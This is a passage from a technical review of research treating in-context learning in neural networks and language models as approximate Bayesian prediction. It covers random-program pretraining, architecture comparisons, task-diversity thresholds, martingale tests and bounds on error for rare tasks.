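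*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies the method to text. Its prior contains only generic rules for how sequences develop, and no language. Its network never trains on real text, so it has to infer anything it uses about a language from its input. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by McCoy and Griffiths, who gave a network a prior over formal languages and then trained it on real English.

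Training of this kind is also linked to data compression, because a predictor can be turned into a compressor whose output is about as many bits long as the predictor's total log loss. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (Elmoznino et al., 2024) points out that for a network that learns from its input, this total includes the loss incurred while learning, since each symbol is encoded by a predictor that has seen only the earlier symbols (prequential coding). If the network loses one bit per symbol until a rule becomes clear, a rule that becomes clear after 5 symbols adds 5 bits to the total and one that takes 50 symbols adds 50, even if the network eventually predicts both perfectly. Minimising the total therefore favours networks that find explanations that are both accurate and quick to learn. How quickly an explanation can be learned depends on the training prior, because the mixture's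 regret against a task with prior weight w is at most log2(1/w) bits.

### Learning from random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues used the same approach to approximate Solomonoff induction, and much of the later work builds on their 2024 experiments. They compared five architectures: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with a stack as extra memory, recurrent networks with a tape instead, and transformers. They trained each in three sizes, with three random initializations per size. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, for a total of 64 million sequences of 256 symbols each. The main tests used 6,000 sequences of the same length.

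The first data source is a variable-order Markov source, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits. It might depend only on the last bit if that bit is 1, but on the last three if it is 0. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over such sources. The largest transformer matched the algorithm's total regret, and their predictions overlapped almost completely on an example sequence. The largest LSTM came close. Larger networks did better in every architecture. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst, and the researchers suspect that training did not find a way to use the tape.

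The second source combined 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which the networks had to learn all at once. The largest transformer performed best by a clear margin.

The third source was the cut-off version of the universal prior. The researchers generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so they changed the sampling probabilities, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that, without the cut-offs, a prior adjusted this way remains universal under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps a positive probability. The proof constructs another universal machine whose ordinary universal prior equals the adjusted one. Changing the sampling probabilities is therefore equivalent to changing the reference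 machine, and it affects predictions from limited data in the same way.

The exact mixture for this source required too much computation, so Grau-Moya and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on its loss. For each test sequence, they removed redundant instructions from the program that generated it and used the prior probability of the shortened program. All the networks had lower loss than this limit, although they had no access to the programs. Regret was lower for larger networks and higher on sequences from longer programs.

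The limit is loose because it is based on one program, while the mixture adds up the weights of every program that prints the same sequence. Suppose the shortened program is 40 bits long, but all the programs that print the sequence have a combined weight of 2^(-30). The mixture's loss is then 30 bits. A network with a loss of 39 bits beats the 40-bit limit but is still 9 bits worse than the mixture. The result shows that the networks learned a great deal about the programs' output, but not how close they came to the exact answer.

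Training on random programs also somewhat improved the networks' performance on the other two sources. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to the Markov data. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a universal machine need not give high probability to the tasks people care about, whereas a language model's training text comes from people.

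The transformers failed on Markov and algorithmic sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTMs did better on the longer Markov sequences, and context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suggest in their review that the transformers' position labels probably caused the failure, because training never included positions beyond 256.

### What the training data leave open

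This failure illustrates the objection by Ebtekar and colleagues that training data alone cannot explain success on unseen inputs, even when the data is synthetic and comes from the universal prior. The random programs used an alphabet of 17 symbols, which allows about 10^315 sequences of 256 symbols. A network that trains on 64 million of them could make any predictions on the rest without raising its training loss.

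The derivation assumes unlimited data, in which every sequence the prior allows appears at its proper frequency. In practice, data is limited, so a network must also predict sequences it has not seen, and how it does so depends on its architecture and training method. The largest LSTM and the largest transformer were trained on the same kind of Markov data, and both performed at or near the exact predictor's level at 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols they behaved very differently, so the data cannot have determined the result there. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend measuring how close the bias of successful architectures, before any training, is to a universal one.

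### Tests on natural data

The exact mixture cannot be computed in practice for language models, so Genewein and colleagues use compression as indirect evidence. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0 percent of its original size and speech recordings to 21.0 percent. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the image data to 61.7 percent, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3 percent. A prior learned from text evidently gives substantial weight to patterns that also occur in images and audio.

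These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. Networks with up to 20 million parameters beat standard compressors even with their own size included, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data may therefore appear between 20 million and a billion parameters. The large and small networks also had different training data, which could explain part of the difference.

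In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured transfer from random programs to natural data. They trained two transformers together from random parameters. In each round, a generator writes programs, a universal machine runs them, and a learner takes one training step on the output. The generator earns a reward when training on its program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have moved since the halfway point of training so far. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because a generator can make any output harder to predict by adding random bytes. A penalty keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs.

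The researchers then tested the learner, with no further training, on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other data. They fitted the results with a power law,

loss = E + A × C^(-α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that no amount of computation removes. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. The fitted values of α were broadly similar for most kinds of data, with DNA as the exception, and comparable to those from training directly on natural data.

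Loss fell much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed universal prior. Both methods used the same space of programs, so the choice of programs within that space made a large difference. Training on random grammars worked well for text and similar data but less consistently for other kinds. No natural data entered the training steps, but it still had some influence on the results because Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

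The success of this method provides little information about the approximation gap, because the generator keeps changing the distribution of programs and so the learner has no single mixture predictor to imitate. The falling loss on natural data shows that the learner's prior is becoming more useful, not that it is approaching a prior fixed in advance.

### Which architectures succeed

The effect of architecture is easiest to see on problems whose exact answer is known. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed such problems in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, with too many possible tasks for a network to memorise. They compared transformers, LSTMs, plain feedforward networks and Mamba, a newer recurrent design in which the input controls how the memory changes.

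The first problem uses a secret one-to-one matching between two sets of 20 items. The network is given some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a new item. After 15 pairs, the exact answer gives each of the 5 unused partners a probability of 0.2. A predictor only has to track which partners have been used.

The second problem is a hidden Markov model, a source that jumps at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol from each. Each sequence has new jump and symbol probabilities, which the network receives at the start. After each symbol, the network must update the probability it assigns to each state, then adjust those probabilities for the next jump. In the third problem, the network receives 16 arbitrary pairs and must then give the partner of one item, which is not identified until after the pairs.

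| Architecture | Matching: error in bits | Hidden Markov model: error in bits | Recall of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

The errors in the table are average differences between the uncertainty of the network's prediction and that of the exact answer. Two predictions can be equally uncertain and still disagree, so the researchers also compared the transformers' full predicted distributions with the exact ones and found very small divergences.

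Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by the operations each architecture can perform. An LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed, such as the set of used partners. Mamba can also carry its probability estimates forward as the hidden state changes. Only the transformer can reliably look up any earlier item by its content, because its attention mechanism compares the current input with everything before it. A lack of parameters does not explain the LSTM's failures. On the hidden Markov problem, the LSTM had 4.8 million parameters and the transformer had 2.7 million. On the recall problem, all three models had about 570,000 to 660,000.

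Their conclusion that LSTMs cannot carry beliefs through changes seems too broad. In the 2023 experiments on coins with changing biases, LSTMs did this almost as well as the exact algorithm. The rules for the changes were the same in all of those sequences, so a network could learn them during training. In the hidden Markov problem, the network has to read new rules each time and apply them, which may be why the LSTM fails.

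The error also depends on the details of training. A transformer with almost the same number of parameters as the one in the table, but tuned for the hidden Markov problem, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table. Mamba's lead in the table therefore reflects the particular networks more than the limits of the two architectures.

In the transformers, attention mostly retrieved the relevant information, and the feedforward layers did most of the numerical updating. Removing any one layer of the network trained on matchings increased its error more than tenfold.

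### When more layers help

Grau-Moya and colleagues note that shortcuts can let a network with fewer than 1,000 layers imitate a program that runs for 1,000 steps. For finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states, a transformer can reproduce T steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T. Such a shortcut is not guaranteed to exist for an arbitrary program.

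Depth can also help in problems that involve no long computation. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied simplified transformers that infer the coefficients of a linear equation from examples. Each layer can extract a limited number of measurements from the examples, and later layers can choose their measurements based on earlier ones. The comparison holds the total number of measurements fixed, so a deeper network's only advantage is this ability to adapt.

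If the coefficients have a normal prior, the network gains nothing by adapting its measurements to earlier results. The remaining uncertainty depends on which measurements it makes but not on their results, so it can choose them all at the start, and one layer does as well as many.

The other prior in the study is shaped like a branching tree. Each branching point corresponds to one coefficient, and only the coefficients along a single path from the root to a leaf are active. A tree with ten levels of branching has 1,023 coefficients, of which only ten are on the path. A ten-layer network can measure the first coefficient, use the result to determine which way the path turns, and then measure the next coefficient on that branch. A single layer with ten measurements has to choose them all without information about the path, so its error is larger. Trained networks matched the theory's quantitative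 predictions. The number of layers a network needs therefore depends on the prior it has to imitate as well as the accuracy required.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measures the effect of depth in more ordinary transformers. In one source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow independent Markov chains. A predictor that uses this structure can learn two 8 × 8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table, which takes far less data. In a harder version with 16 symbols, the assignment of symbols to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. The table gives the extra loss per symbol compared with the exact predictor, with two values where the paper reports two training runs.

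| Source | Two layers (bits) | Larger network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a known assignment, largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 with four layers |
| One chain of 64 symbols, largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 with four layers |
| Unknown choice among three types of source, after 4 symbols | 0.0197 and 0.0190 | 0.0052 and 0.0025 with four layers |
| Pairs with a secret assignment, after 1,024 symbols | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 in both runs with eight layers |

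The four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences as the two-layer ones, so their improvement came from the change in network. The eight-layer networks trained on four times as much data, so the last row combines the effects of a different network and more data. On that source, the two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 symbols as a single chain and ignores the pairs. They had learned to predict fairly well without making much use of the hidden structure.

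### What size leaves unchanged

Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on sources outside the training prior. They took the source with a known assignment and secretly shuffled its 64 symbols. The exact predictor for the original prior decodes each symbol with the old assignment, under which the two values no longer follow independent chains. Its prior gives the shuffled source zero probability, so more data can't correct the mistake. After 1,024 symbols from strongly patterned sources, its loss was still 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The two-layer transformer's loss was 2.309 bits higher.

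Almost all of this loss comes from the prior, and only 0.010 bits come from the approximation. Adding layers did make a difference earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, four layers reduced the transformer's distance from the exact predictor from 0.209 to 0.062 bits, but the exact predictor was itself badly wrong at that point.

Failures on longer sequences are less uniform. Agarwal and colleagues trained a tuned transformer on hidden Markov sequences with 20 predictions, and its error rose from 0.000075 bits at that length to 0.029 bits on sequences with 50. When they trained the network with attention disabled in the top two layers, its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50. Both networks looked accurate at the training length, and the loss there was a poor guide to how much they would differ on longer sequences. A larger network may stay accurate on longer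 sequences if its design suits the task, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

A different problem arises when a predictor has to act. Genewein and colleagues describe "causal delusions", in which a network treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a network is trained on records of an expert who always knows which of two boxes holds a prize and opens that box. The exact mixture predictor, used in the expert's place, opens each box half the time. After opening either box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box held the prize in every record, but it is wrong half the time.

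A larger network trained on the same records would imitate this mistake more closely. Pedro Ortega has proposed fixing it by changing the update rule so that the agent treats its actions as choices and learns only from what happens in response. After opening the left box, the agent would still assign a probability of 0.5 to the prize being there until it looked inside.

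## Which prior a trained network acts on

A network whose predictions come close to the mixture predictor's in training should act on the prior behind its training data. Some trained networks act on a different prior, and their average loss may not reveal it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer the prior from a network's predictions, both for small networks trained on known tasks and for language models, whose training prior nobody can write down.

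### Reading a prior from continuations

A single prediction reveals little about the prior that produced it. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks the coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. Both give the first toss a 0.5 probability of heads. They differ when they generate long sequences by repeatedly drawing a toss from their own prediction and adding it to the input. The first learner produces about half heads, while the second produces all heads or all tails. After its first toss, the second learner is certain that every later toss will match.

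Aswadi and colleagues relied on this difference to recover the uniform prior of their coin network from the share of ones in each generated sequence. The method, called predictive Monte Carlo, also works for other hidden parameters that a long sequence reveals. If the sequences start from observed data instead of an empty input, the recovered values estimate the posterior. In one test, the researchers gave the network 32 tosses containing 5 ones and had it generate 450 more, repeating this 1,000 times. The resulting shares closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18.

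The estimate is slightly imprecise because the sequences are finite. Even if a network were certain that the coin was fair, the share of heads in its 450-toss sequences would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.024, so the method could not distinguish that certainty from a narrow spread of biases around 0.5.

Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to three harder kinds of task.

| Task | Hidden parameter | Network size | Sequences generated to recover the prior |
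|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing balls of 12 colours from an urn | 12 proportions | 118,000 parameters | 1,024, each of 255 draws |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | 3.5 million parameters | 3,000, each of 56 examples |
| Markov chain with 10 states | 100 transition probabilities | 100,000 parameters | 1,024, each of 400 steps |

The researchers trained each network on a fixed set of tasks drawn at random from a broad distribution. With eight training tasks, or four for the Markov chains, the recovered prior matched one that gives those tasks equal weight rather than the broad distribution, though less closely for the Markov chains. With thousands of tasks, these two priors are nearly the same, so the recovered prior can't show which one a network acts on.

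The regression network gave a less clear result on input from a new task. Its recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the eight training tasks nor the one for the broad distribution. The network may have had an unusual posterior, or predictive Monte Carlo may have failed to recover it. The method relies on a network's predictions settling down as a generated sequence grows, which happens with an exact mixture over such tasks but may not happen with an approximation.

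Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because no test of the assumption is computationally practical. They describe several attempts to check it on TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data. TabPFN violated some sufficient conditions for the assumption, and tests of a weaker condition were inconclusive because they needed too much computation. Even so, the uncertainty ranges that one group derived from TabPFN's continuations contained the true value about as often as they should.

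### The task-diversity threshold

A network is usually trained on only a sample of the tasks it will later be given, so it can be compared with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor is the mixture over the training tasks alone, and the generalising predictor is the mixture over the whole distribution they came from.

Suppose a mint makes coins of every bias equally often, and a network trains on tosses of only two of them, which land heads 30 percent and 80 percent of the time. The network then receives 100 tosses of a new coin, 50 of them heads. These tosses are about 800,000 times more likely under the 30 percent coin than under the 80 percent coin, so the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 30 percent coin and predicts heads with probability 0.3. The generalising predictor predicts heads with probability 0.5. The memorising predictor does better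 on the two training coins, so minimising training loss favours it.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer would imitate. Each task was a linear equation with eight hidden coefficients, and the network received up to 16 noisy examples of it. Here the generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that pulls the estimated coefficients toward zero. The researchers varied the number of training tasks up to about a million while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

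With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on new tasks far from any it had trained on, where the memorising predictor was much worse. Its training loss was higher than the memorising predictor would have had.

To test whether the network had not trained for long enough to memorise so many tasks, Raventós and colleagues gave it more sequences per task. The extra data moved it toward the memorising predictor with between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, as expected, but closer to ridge regression with 32,768 or more. In a smaller network, the change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for four times as long did not shift it.

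They also tested whether the transformer was just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

The threshold rose only moderately with the number of coefficients, even though the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. In small networks, adding capacity raised the threshold.

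Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the exact answer for the training tasks, but it is very close to the exact answer for another prior. Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in the recovered posteriors for all three kinds of task they studied. In the urn experiment, the shift appeared in the posteriors after 16 draws but not in a comparison of the predictions over the same draws.

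### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why a network would adopt the predictor with the higher training loss. They treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The generalising predictor has an advantage at the start because it is simpler, as it does not have to store a list of tasks. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, so evidence in its favour builds up. After N training steps, the base-2 logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

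γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, in bits. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. They fit α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour, then model the network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

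For example, suppose γ is 1, the complexity term is 1,000 bits and memorising saves 0.01 bits. If all the evidence counted in full (α = 0), the odds would be even after 100,000 steps. With α = 0.5, this would take 10 billion steps, or 40 billion if the complexity term doubled. The number of steps before the switch to memorising therefore grows faster than the number of tasks.

This explains an effect called transient generalisation, in which a network trained on a moderate number of tasks first behaves like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. The prior it acts on therefore depends on when its developers stop training.

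Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on transformers trained on urns, linear regression and a classification problem. They used 72 combinations of settings, with 11 training runs in each, and fitted only three numbers per combination. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, matched 92 percent of the classification networks' answers, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn networks' predictions. The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller for wider networks, which also memorised more.

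Without the exponent β, the formula would give each predictor the weight 2^(-K), as Solomonoff's prior does. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the transformers preferred the simpler predictor, but much less strongly than this prior would.

The close fit shows that a trade-off between fit and complexity describes the switch well, but not that gradient descent carries out a Bayesian comparison. Compressed size is also only a rough measure of complexity for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalising predictor's code size by five to get a good fit. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also levelled off before they fully matched the memorising predictor, which the formula does not predict.

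The two groups' measurements are compatible, but the groups disagree about what would happen above the threshold in training runs much longer than either carried out. Raventós and colleagues found that longer training kept moving the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors, but faster toward the memorising one. They expect such networks to start memorising eventually, though this could take an extremely long time if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

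### Tests beyond average loss

Predictors with different priors can have nearly the same loss on the training distribution, and average loss can be low despite large errors on rare tasks. Feder and Urbanke warn that good average loss alone is not evidence of Bayesian behaviour. They therefore calculated how the exact predictor would respond in situations where other predictors would respond differently, and checked whether their transformers matched it. One of these checks was the test with shuffled symbols, in which the transformer lost almost exactly as much as the exact predictor.

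| Quantity | Exact predictor (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from a narrower prior on coins, over 256 tosses | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per symbol after two hidden chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saving per symbol from using the order of symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

One network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another trained on coins with every bias from 0 to 1. Both then predicted the same tosses of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The difference between their losses was almost exactly the reduction in loss that an exact predictor gets from using the narrower prior instead of the broader one.

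In the next test, the researchers used the source of paired values with a known assignment, but changed the transition probabilities of one or both of its Markov chains partway through a sequence. No training sequence had contained such a change. An exact predictor whose prior excludes these changes keeps combining evidence from before and after them, and its extra loss is twice as large when both chains change as when one does. The transformer showed the same doubling. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would also show it, so this result by itself provides little evidence about the prior.

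To measure how much the order of symbols helps prediction, they trained one network on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn only how often each symbol appears. They then compared the two networks' losses on ordinary sequences. After 64 symbols from one source, the network trained on ordinary sequences had a loss 0.263 bits per symbol lower, with a standard error of 0.028. On a source whose order carried no information, it did slightly worse than the network trained on shuffled sequences, as the exact predictor also would.

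A further test used symbols that appeared for the first time in a sequence, so the network had not yet seen what usually followed them. In one source, the probabilities after every symbol were variations on a single hidden table, so evidence about other symbols was useful. The larger transformers stayed within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor. In the hardest case, the transformer lost 0.012 bits more than the exact predictor, while a predictor that only counted symbols lost 0.211 bits more. A transformer trained on a source with no shared table gave all 64 possible successors of a new symbol almost equal probability, which is correct for that prior.

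These results are better evidence of a particular implicit prior than a low loss would be, because a network could have failed each test while predicting well on average. They do not show that the network calculates posterior weights internally, which Feder and Urbanke acknowledge.

### The martingale test

Since the exact predictor for a language model is out of reach, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian predictor has when it treats the order of observations as irrelevant. Given the data so far, it must assign the same probabilities to the next observation as to any later one:

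p(observation n + 1 = z | data) = p(observation n + k = z | data), for every k.

This is called the martingale property. Imagined further data cannot change a predictor's probabilities on average. The earlier mixture of a fair and an always-heads coin has this property. After three heads, it predicts heads with probability 0.735. An imagined fourth head would raise this to 0.82, and an imagined tail would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.735 and 0.265, these average to 0.735. A model violates the property if it starts at 0.6, moves to 0.7 after an imagined head and stays at 0.6 after an imagined tail, because its average prediction rises to 0.66 without any new data.

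Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have results. A company could ask a language model to fill in the other 50 and use the completed data to decide whether to stop early. The trial's design makes the order of patients irrelevant, but a model that violates this property could give different answers depending on which missing patient it fills in first.

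Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The martingale property held over short continuations, but over longer ones the predictions drifted in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

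That conclusion applies to priors under which order is irrelevant. Suppose a learner sees heads, tails, heads, tails and gives most of its weight to a coin that alternates. It predicts heads for the next toss and tails for the one after, so it fails the test even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Order matters in almost all text, so a language model might reasonably keep some weight on explanations in which order matters, even when the numbers in its input are independent draws. Its answer would still be wrong for the drug trial, where the user knows that order is irrelevant.

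Passing the test does not prove Bayesian learning either. A predictor could move its probability of heads a tenth of the way toward 1 after each head and a tenth of the way toward 0 after each tail. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.55 or 0.45, which average 0.5. At every later step, the average of its two possible next values, weighted by its own probabilities, also equals its current value. But it gives 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head, whereas a prior that ignores order would give the same probability in both cases.

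### Testing and teaching language models

A language model can give a poor answer because it starts from a poor prior or because it updates badly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes using sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often favoured one side before seeing any flips, and flips in the input influenced them more than explicit statements of the coin's bias. Their updates were broadly Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to miscalibrated priors, which enough flips could overcome.

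The apparent conflict with the martingale results may arise because the two tests are sensitive to different errors. Gupta and colleagues supplied flips and compared the models' updates with Bayesian ones, whereas Falck and colleagues let the models continue at length from their own output. A drift of 0.001 per step would be hard to see in a single update but could add up to 0.1 over 100 steps.

The more recent *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry and colleagues, 2026) reports larger failures. It tested whether language models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another and whether the models could recover a known posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated in context. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, they improved drastically, avoiding many of these failures, and could closely approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula.

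A model can write a program to apply Bayes' rule instead of relying on its single-pass predictions to do the updating, but it still has to choose the program's prior and likelihood. If it assumes the wrong population of coins, the program's answer will be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

Another approach is to train a language model on the answers of an exact Bayesian predictor. Qiu and colleagues call this Bayesian teaching, and report in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* that it improves how models update. One advantage is that a probability carries more information than an outcome. In the two-coin example, the frequency of heads in 100 examples of what followed three heads would typically be off by about 0.04, while a single answer of 0.735 from the teacher gives the exact value.

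The disadvantage is that the student can learn the teacher's prior along with its way of updating. If half the coins it is later tested on always land heads, the right answer after three heads is 0.944, and a student that still answers 0.735 has copied an assumption that no longer holds. A model can also keep a poor prior of its own. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) states such a limit. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that most of the deviations came from priors.

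### When a departure is an error

Whether departing from the written prior is a mistake depends partly on which tasks come next. In the example of the mint, the generalising predictor loses about 2 bits more than the memorising one over 100 tosses of a training coin, but about 11 bits less on a new coin that lands heads 50 times. It is the better choice if more than about one sequence in six comes from a new coin of this kind. If every future sequence comes from the two training coins, the same behaviour is an error. The training loss can't show which case applies, because it is an average over the training coins alone.

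Some departures from the ideal Bayesian prior are errors whatever tasks come later. If the order of patients is known to be irrelevant, a prior that reflects this gives the same predictions for every order. Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same patients never raises its expected log loss, and lowers it whenever the predictions differ. A transformer that acts like ridge regression doesn't make this kind of error, because its predictions are close to those of an exact Bayesian learner with a broader prior than the one its training set implied.

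## How a small average error becomes a large error on rare tasks

Training loss is an average over tasks, so a network can come very close to the mixture predictor overall and still do badly on a task that rarely appears. Li and Teng calculate how large the network's error on one particular task can be, assuming only that its approximation gap is at most η.

The network's extra loss on a task can be as large as roughly η, its average extra loss, divided by the task's prior weight. If a task has a weight of one in a million, only a millionth of the extra loss on it counts toward the average, so an average of 0.01 bits is compatible with an extra loss of about 10,000 bits on that task.

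### The bound for a single task

Li and Teng use the same measure as Solomonoff's bound, the total squared error over a whole sequence. For a task with prior weight w, they prove that the network's expected total is at most

1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term is there even for an exact predictor, and the second is the price of approximation.

If η = 0.01 and w = 2^(-20) (about one in a million), the log term is 20 and η/w is about 10,500, so the bound is about 11,500. The exact predictor's total error on the same task is at most 20 ln 2, or about 14.

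Under the universal prior, a task with a complexity of K bits has a weight w of roughly 2^(-K). Each extra bit adds about 0.7 to the exact predictor's limit but doubles the approximation term. For a 40-bit task, η/w is about 11 billion, and halving η offsets only one bit of complexity. Li and Teng show that no better bound of this kind exists. However small η is, there are infinitely many computable sources on which some predictor with gap η has an error of the same order as the bound.

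### The rare-prefix construction

One can prove that the bound is tight by making the exact predictor worse where this barely affects the average error. Suppose there are 2^20 tasks with equal weights. Each begins with its own 20-bit code and then continues with a fixed sequence. Every code is equally likely, so the mixture predictor gives each of the first 20 bits a probability of 0.5. After the code, only one task fits, so the mixture predictor predicts the rest with certainty.

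The damaged copy takes five steps to build and assess.

1. Choose one task. Its code has a probability of 2^(-20) under the mixture, but it appears every time the data come from that task.
2. Copy all the mixture's predictions except the N that follow this code in the chosen task's sequence. Replace those with 0.5.
3. Work out the effect on η. Each replaced prediction loses one bit, and the code appears with probability 2^(-20), so the gap is N × 2^(-20) bits.
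4. Make N as large as the gap allows. For η = 0.01, N is 10,485.
5. Work out the error on the chosen task. Each replaced prediction is off by 0.5 for both possible symbols, which gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The total is about 5,200.

The copy meets the requirement η ≤ 0.01, but its error on the chosen task is about 5,200 higher than the mixture's.

The construction needs a prefix that is almost as rare under the mixture as the task itself. If many common tasks began with the same prefix, damaging the predictions after it would increase the average error much more. For the universal prior, Li and Teng use sequences that start with m ones and a zero, followed by m bits chosen so that the whole prefix has no description shorter than m bits, and then zeros forever. They prove that such a prefix has probability at most a constant times 2^(-K) under the mixture, where K is the complexity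 of the task.

### Why the average case escapes

The damaged copy's excess error, averaged over all 2^20 tasks, is only 5,242/2^20, or 0.005. Li and Teng prove that for any predictor with gap η, the prior-weighted average of the excess squared error is at most η ln 2, which is 0.007 here.

Averaging the single-task bound would not give this result, because the bound assumes the worst case for each task, and the worst cases can't all happen at once. A predictor that uses its whole gap of 0.01 bits on one code must match the mixture everywhere else. In the average, a task's weight w cancels the 1/w in its approximation term, so each task contributes η. The total would be about 10,500 bits with 2^20 tasks and infinite with infinitely many.

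The proof uses the fact that the mixture's prediction is a weighted average of the tasks' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any given value equals the spread of the numbers around their average plus the squared distance from that average to the value. In the two-coin example, the mixture predicts 0.735 after three heads and the network predicts 0.70. The network's mean squared distance from the two coins' probabilities is 0.0635. Of this, 0.0623 is the spread around 0.735, which is also the mixture's error, and 0.0012 is the squared distance between the network and the mixture. Added up over every point in every sequence, the network's average error equals the mixture's average error plus the total squared distance between the network and the mixture, and that total distance is at most η ln 2.

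This works for squared error and log loss, but not for every reasonable score. Li and Teng give a counterexample with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose a sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros otherwise. At the first step, the mixture predicts a one with probability 0.75, for an average score of 0.451. Predicting a one with probability 0.9 improves the score to 0.419. Because the mixture isn't the best predictor under this score, a small departure from it can increase the error by more than a multiple of η. The single-task bound holds for all three scores.

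Li and Teng suggest that the contrast helps explain why language models do well on average on benchmarks but fail on rare tasks. This pattern is consistent with the theory, though benchmarks rarely give questions the same weight as the training data did.

### Training more on rare tasks

If the tasks a network meets in use have different weights from those in training, its expected error lies between the average case and the worst case. Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers this situation. Suppose no task's weight in use is more than C times its weight in training. Then the network's average excess over the exact predictor for the new weights is at most

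(ln 2) × (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))².

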